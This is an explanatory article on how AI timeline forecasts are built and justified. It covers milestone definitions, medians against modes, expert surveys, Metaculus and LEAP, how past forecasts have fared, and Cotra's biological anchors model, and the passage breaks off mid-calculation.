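# How forecasters justify AI timeline predictions, and whether debating their assumptions is productive

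## What does an AI timeline forecast claim, and what would count as justifying it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over future dates, though most people see it given as a single year. Some forecasters survey AI researchers or pool the guesses of crowds, some project the growth of computing power or of scores on tests of AI ability, and some write scenarios, with dates, of how the coming years might go.

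Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and got a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The dates differ partly because the two groups disagree about the future and partly because they dated different events.

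### What the date refers to

Forecasters usually call what they are predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, splits its arrival into three events. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then enters widely used products, and later has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these events can be long or short. Productivity gains in American factories trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right.

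Most of the milestones in current use date a capability:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder | AI does any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for each human research engineer, on 5% of the company's computing budget |
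| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or Industrial Revolution did |

The same label can have different definitions. Some surveys use HLMI for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the one in the table. Wording can also change the forecast when the respondents are the same. Grace's respondents gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues say the second date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But "automatable" means that machines could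 do the work, whether or not anyone adopts them, so slow adoption is a doubtful explanation for the 69-year gap.

Records of one person's forecasts can mix milestones too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018, but the November 2020 entry is for the "point of no return" and the November 2023 entry is for automating 99% of remote jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), visible AI takeover, and human extinction as separate things to forecast.

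### Median and mode

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster held these views about some milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 78% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, though the forecaster gives that year only a 20% chance. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, falls in the middle of 2029. Both describe the same belief. They differ because the distribution is skewed to the right, since the milestone cannot arrive much before now but can arrive very late. An average date would not help, because the milestone may never arrive, and that outcome has no date to include in the average.

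Actual forecasts have this shape, often more strongly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave their distributions for the arrival of Automated Coder. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% date is less than three years before his median, while his 90% date is more than forty years after it.

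### How a most likely year became a firm prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely. At the launch, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that the rest of the team had later medians. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The scenario's foreword did not include a plain note about the mode and median until 22 November 2025.

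At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described the timeline as "delayed", contrasting 2027 with the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The group objected that this compared the mode (the most likely year) of an old forecast with a new model's output at median settings. Those settings were also Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's.

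Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These are delays of roughly two and a half and three and a half years, so The Independent's figure of about three years was not far off. The error was in the starting point, because none of the scenario's authors had a median of 2027 when they published it.

They conceded that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. According to their comments on the post, they also wrote to each outlet, and the only one that replied denied any mistake. Journalists were neither the first nor the last to add to the confusion. In an August 2026 interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely, but he left open whether that meant the median or the mode. By then the forecast dates were getting earlier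 again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November 2026 post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which could lead readers to take 2027 as the original claim.

### A model's output is not yet a forecast

Forecasters who build a model rarely adopt its answer unchanged. They adjust it for whatever the model omits, and the result is their all-things-considered forecast. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), the research supplement to AI 2027, presents two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. With Lifland's inputs, the models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his all-things-considered median was 2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch also adjusted its forecast, from January 2032 within the model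 to November 2033 overall, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*.

This group, at least, publishes its reasons for such adjustments. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. For TED-AI he soon adjusted the other way, to a date a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research. He gives reasons for the direction of each shift but chooses its size by intuition. The group also says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Finding a flaw in the model therefore does not refute the forecast, and the forecast coming true would not show that the model is right.

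Forecasts also differ in their assumptions about human choices. The April 2025 supplement assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. Other material from the group implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns. In August 2026, the group's members acknowledged that they had not thought much about the matter and that some had been assuming the opposite. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

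A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ greatly from a forecast of what will actually happen. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development, but also see a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The chance that the milestone actually arrives by then is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. If governments do impose a pause, a late arrival is little evidence of whether the 50% was sound.

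### The four parts of a timeline argument

Behind most quantitative timelines stands an argument with four parts: a measured quantity, a rule for projecting it, a threshold, and a bridge from that threshold to the milestone. The simplest recent example comes from the August 2026 update. The quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors project uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, had uplift minus 1 double every five months, and set the threshold for Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

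months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so the forecast's justification depends on the evidence for its inputs. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for current uplift is a judgement between two results. A trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself believed was too low. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. The threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the forecast by less than four months.

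The projection rule is an assumption with some evidence behind it. Anthropic's staff reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but this doesn't establish that the growth will last another twenty-one. To justify the rule, a forecaster needs both a curve that fits the past and a cause that will keep operating, such as continued growth in computing power.

The choice of threshold affects the forecast far more with other quantities. The April 2025 models used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's type of test, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Both used a doubling time of four and a half months, and at that rate Lifland's range alone covers about five years of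 progress. The group now says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to Automated Coder.

The bridge is the easiest part to overlook. Imagine that AI did 95% of a company's coding instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old pace. Work would go 20 times as fast, yet the company would still need its engineers. An uplift of 20 therefore amounts to an Automated Coder only if the remaining work doesn't require people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Two people can expect identical scores and still hold different timelines because one of them thinks the scores are a poor proxy for progress towards HLMI. More benchmark data will not settle such a disagreement, which Epoch AI sees as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

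### Where forecasters disagree

Sarma and colleagues sort the substantive disagreements into three cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's forecast.

The capability crux is whether present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether AI needs fundamentally new ideas. This is a dispute about both the projection rule (whether the curve will continue) and the bridge (whether the curve leads to AGI). Sarma and colleagues would look for evidence in training runs costing $10 billion or more, particularly in whether the resulting systems can handle tasks unlike any they have encountered.

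Diffusion is the speed at which AGI, once it exists, would transform the economy. Some forecasters expect it to be slow because of regulation, liability, reorganisation and the need for physical machinery, while others reply that very capable AI could remove many of these obstacles itself. Someone can consistently expect AGI soon and economic change much later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will settle the disagreement about diffusion, because both sides would predict weak effects today.

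The takeoff crux is how fast AI will improve after it reaches roughly human level. If AI can do AI research, progress may accelerate until years of it take only months, or shortages of hardware, data and ideas may hold it back. Here too, definitions differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by how fast the economy doubles. The most useful evidence is how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the AI companies hold most of that evidence. That is why so many forecasts changed in response to METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

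Sarma and colleagues judge that substantial disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They base this on a reading of the literature, not on an experiment of their own, and they do not say what share of the disagreement is verbal. Their evidence is still enough to rule out the view that forecasters disagree only because they define terms differently.

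### What would make a debate productive

There are three reasonable tests of whether arguing about these premises achieves anything.

One is convergence, meaning that the participants' forecasts are closer together after the debate. This is easy to measure but can be misread, because people also converge by deferring to one another. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the three and a half months he drew from the Anthropic surveys, partly because he gave weight to the impressions of two researchers he respects. Such deference may be wise, but it brings forecasts closer together without adding evidence.

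A second test is accuracy, which is the purpose of a forecast, but applying it requires waiting. Few forecasts of advanced AI have come due, and one arrival date provides little evidence about whether a wide distribution was right. If the milestone came in 2032, for example, that would not show that the imaginary forecaster with a mode of 2027 was wrong. Forecasts of nearer events, such as next year's benchmark scores, can be scored sooner, but they test only the measured quantity and the projection rule, not the threshold or the bridge.

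The third test is whether a debate exposes a mistaken calculation or an unstated premise, which it can do even if every participant leaves with the same date as before. The AI Futures Project passed this test when its members discovered that they disagreed about whether their forecasts allowed for a slowdown, although this emerged from the group's own discussion and not from a dispute with opponents. A debate can pass this test sooner than the others because it requires neither agreement nor the arrival of the milestone.

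## How much support do expert surveys and crowd forecasts give?

Many people who quote an AI timeline have not made their own projection. They take the date from a survey of AI researchers or a forecasting website, because informed people, or people whose earlier forecasts came true, believe it. This justification by deference is respectable (most people know the age of the universe only this way), but it is only as strong as the source's reliability on the kind of question at hand. It also leaves out the measured quantity, projection rule, threshold and bridge that someone else would need to rebuild the forecast. If AI advances faster than the source expected, a person who has only the date cannot tell which premise failed or how much to revise the date.

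Surveys do collect a few reasons along with the dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if various inputs, such as funding, data and the fall in the price of computing, had been halved. Respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered most, though so many answered 0% or 100% that Grace's team suspected some had misunderstood the question. The survey's date for human-level AI doesn't follow from these answers, because researchers gave it separately as a bare judgement.

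### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Grace's team told them to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, and it may not match any respondent's answer. Fitting and averaging the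 curves both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so another analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

By this method, the median date barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then came thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey (2047). ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its pool of respondents from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

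The format of the question affected the answers more than that eventful year did. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their 2047 figure gives the two equal weight. The move towards earlier dates is better supported, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years that both formats together had produced in 2022.

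Dates also depend on who answers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. An older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median between 2040 and 2050 for a less demanding version of HLMI. Its respondents came from several groups, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that people at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the earliest dates. These people have thought about the question more than most, but they also chose the field partly because they take the prospect seriously. AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting AI researchers in general. Its response rate in 2023 was 15%, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares favourably with the 4% of another large survey, but the results still don't include the views of most of the field.

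### Two questions, 69 years apart

Another 774 respondents in 2023 estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive. Grace's team defined this as the time when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. Their median estimate was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to take over every occupation were more than sixty years apart. The two dates should nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Because the gap appears in all three surveys, it is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

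Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. Another is that respondents answered questions about specific occupations before estimating when full automation would arrive. They estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking through these examples may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

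None of these explanations shows that 2047 is more accurate than the later date. The later date is better if concrete examples help people think, but not if they merely make automation feel remote. The gap does show that researchers have no settled date in mind before they are surveyed. They work one out when asked, and the wording influences their answer. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) openly calls the headline HLMI figure biased because it leaves out the answers on full automation. People who quote 2047 alone leave out the same answers, usually without saying so.

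When asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the researchers surveyed named computer and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers against 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to speed up its own development, assume nearly the reverse order. The researchers' answer may reflect only that they know the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing.

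### Metaculus

Survey respondents can't update their answers after the survey closes, and they face no penalty for careless ones. Metaculus, a forecasting website, addresses both problems by letting anyone enter a forecast, revise it when news arrives and build up a public score. The site combines each person's latest forecast into a community estimate, giving more weight to recent forecasts. However, participants choose whether to take part and which questions to answer, and the crowd can be small. The community estimate of 42.4% for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a question about a set of very hard mathematics problems, came from 22 people.

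Scoring a forecast requires criteria that someone can check, and some of the criteria used for AGI are odd. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. A stronger version of the question includes assembling a model car. An AI company might automate its entire research staff without meeting these criteria, because nobody had entered one system for every test or connected it to a robot. A system could also meet the weaker criteria and be of little use in a laboratory. "Metaculus expects AGI by 2030" is therefore a forecast about a list of tests, and readers have to judge for themselves what passing those tests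 would imply about anything of wider importance.

Sarma and colleagues report that the dates on both questions have moved from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025, even though one question includes robotics. Surveys, crowds and computing-power models have all moved earlier, but not independently. People who forecast on Metaculus read the surveys and the models, and everyone involved saw ChatGPT. Their agreement shows that the same events impressed many people, which is some evidence, but much weaker than separate confirmations would be. Sarma and colleagues give this agreement too much weight when they treat the methods as independent and the shared shift as stronger evidence than any one of them.

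Metaculus has some track record on AI questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the site in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Most questions that can build a track record ask about the next few years, while the AGI questions that people quote may stay open for much longer.

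### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel that combines features of expert surveys and crowd forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records on short-term questions) and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. They explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute can follow how the same people change their minds.

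The most useful thing LEAP has measured is how far its experts disagree. When analysts pool many people's probability distributions into one, the variance of the result has two sources:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance between people's central estimates

The first term is the uncertainty that individual forecasters report, and the second is their disagreement with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement. On whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward) by 2040, the experts' median was 60%. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median doesn't show this spread, and the procedure gives no way to tell which quarter has the better reasons.

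In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about economic effects mainly because they differ over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ over how soon it will exist. Two experts may therefore accept the same timeline and still disagree about wages and growth.

LEAP's date for AGI comes from the panel's eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median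 was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The chance of arrival is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). This puts the median date as most readers would understand it, the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, in the late 2050s, though the estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers. The experts were also forecasting the year in which more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than the year it arrives.

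The institute uses the panel's verdict because forecasts of a vague event can't be scored until someone judges whether it happened, but this method has caused trouble. An earlier wave of the survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that these are different quantities. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everybody would recognise it should answer 23%, and so should an expert who thinks it impossible but expects 23% of the panel to be misled by hype.

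titotal also argued that many respondents had probably misread the long question and given a plain probability after all, in which case nobody knows what the average measures. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but defended questions that it can score and maintained that its main findings stood. The 23% still circulates in the old form. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives it as the "odds" of rapid progress. The newer AGI question is better, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though the answer still depends on how the panel will judge.

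### How the forecasts have fared

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is also a LEAP panellist, compared the forecasts of experts, superforecasters, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had been the furthest behind events, with AI experts somewhat closer. The main comparisons are these:

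| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
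| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by more. LEAP's survey opened on 20 April, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that more than doubled the record and came close to what experts expected for the end of December. Todd's forecast for that date was six hours.

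According to Todd, company leaders did better than their reputation suggests. They were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. This test is looser than the others because it relies on the leaders' public remarks, not their answers to the same questions. In Todd's comparison, AI 2027 was also among the most accurate forecasts. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

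Forecasts depended a good deal on who was asked, and not every group expected slow progress. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, examined a survey that asked people early on to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. It reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, expected a lower score for a full year later. The survey's median forecast was also close on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1 against a result of 1.13). Participants were too optimistic about fixing real software bugs (88% against 80.9%) and too pessimistic about cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%) and simple computer use (60% against 72.6%).

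The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 but published only in 2026, the median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had said 2050, so the forecast moved later despite another year of progress. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community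 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, almost three decades before the survey's median date.

Todd had done no better, putting the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. One of the few people he credits with foreseeing the progress in mathematics is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

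These misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to five independent ones. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes his own early errors mostly to doubting that the faster trend would last. Anyone with the same doubt would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Similarly, someone who expected fast progress for poor reasons would have scored well on nearly everything.

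### Always twenty years away?

An older criticism of AI predictions is that forecasters keep pushing the date back as it gets closer. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had already failed. Critics still use such findings against surveys. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres cites a 2012 result that experts' long-range AI predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

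A forecast of 15 to 25 years is convenient because it is near enough to interest people but too distant to be checked soon. Some recent medians fall in this range. The median forecast was 24 years away for HLMI in the 2023 survey, and 24 years away for AGI among LEAP's experts in 2026.

The finding is limited because Armstrong and Sotala used predictions that people had chosen to publish, which probably favours striking dates, and had to turn some vague statements into single years. Estimates from systematic surveys have not stayed within the band. *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes a 1973 survey in which most respondents said 50 years or more. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the predicted date itself moved earlier.

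It can also be rational to predict every year that human-level AI is the same distance away. Suppose it depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have waited. A forecaster's median should then always be about 20 years away, because the chance of going 20 years without the discovery is 0.966^20, or about 50%. The pattern Armstrong and Sotala found is a reason to ask how a forecaster arrived at a date, but it is little evidence about whether the date is too early or too late.

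### From short-term accuracy to distant dates

The case for deferring to people with good records also requires that skill on questions about next year carries over to questions about the 2040s, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they learn. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years. They were badly wrong about mathematics, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how soon AI will be able to do wiring. Someone who thought mathematical reasoning was the main obstacle to HLMI, or who expects AI researchers to solve robotics quickly, should change their forecast a lot because of the proof, while someone who thought the main obstacle was physical work should hardly change theirs. The survey did not ask respondents which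 of these views they held.

People also seem to hold near-term and long-term expectations somewhat separately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. They now expected several near-term milestones sooner, but their median for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The panel was small and the change in the HLMI median was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that expecting near-term milestones sooner had led respondents to expect HLMI sooner.

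The superforecasters complicate both kinds of deference. They earned their reputation on questions about geopolitics, and they used to expect slower AI progress than the experts did. But by spring 2026 they were giving earlier dates than the experts both for AGI and for eight-hour tasks at 80% success (2028 against 2030). Giving them less weight because they underestimated AI would now mean discounting the earlier forecast.

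The most direct test comes from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about risks up to 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those views were about catastrophe rather than AI's arrival, so the result does not apply exactly to AI timelines. On the short-term questions, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

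## How do models based on computing power arrive at a date?

Forecasters who use models based on computing power estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system of the required ability, then work out when an AI company could afford that much. Unlike a survey, this method makes the premises behind its date explicit, so anyone who rejects one can change it and recalculate.

The best known of these models is Biological Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a company could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI, which she took to mean AI that would raise the rate of economic growth roughly tenfold.

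One half of her model estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and the other estimates when somebody could pay for it. The model measures computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

### Six anchors

The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it as a guide to how much computation is enough. But the computation that produced a brain could be counted over one childhood or over all of animal evolution. She therefore considered six hypotheses, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the weights in this table, which are her probabilities that each anchor is right.

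| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient machines | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
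| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from weeks or years at a time | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Calculating two of the anchors takes only multiplication. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the operations performed each second, assuming that about 10^21 worm-like ancestors were alive at any moment and that each performed 10^4 operations a second. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10^15 operations a second by a billion seconds, then by a further 1,000 to reach 10^27. She added the last factor partly because neural networks need far more data than children do. GPT-3's training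 text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She then gave less weight to amounts of computing that companies could already afford, reasoning that one of them would have built a transformative model if so little were enough. This raised the median to 10^28.

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. Weighting the anchors expresses doubt about which one is relevant. It doesn't cancel out errors as averaging repeated measurements would. David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

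### One anchor worked through

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much experience as a person does in one second. P is the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The term in brackets is the number of H-second stretches of experience that training requires, and it grows with the size of the model.

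The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its central inputs are:

- F = 10^16. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 operations a second and assumed that a human-designed system would need ten times as many.
- P = 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She derived it from the usual ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks.
- H = 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, or just under nine hours.
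- K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, from the way data requirements grow in smaller networks. Together with P, they give about 6.5 × 10^14 stretches of experience.

The product is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median is lower, at 3 × 10^34, because it comes from combining whole probability distributions instead of single values. This sevenfold difference changes the date by only about two years.

### From a quantity of computation to a year

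Three trends make the training run affordable. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

A simplified version shows how these produce a date. Suppose that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years. By 2025 a company can afford 4 × 10^26 FLOP, while the medium-horizon requirement has fallen from 3 × 10^34 to 7.5 × 10^33. The trends then supply 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 doublings a year, or 1.3 in total:

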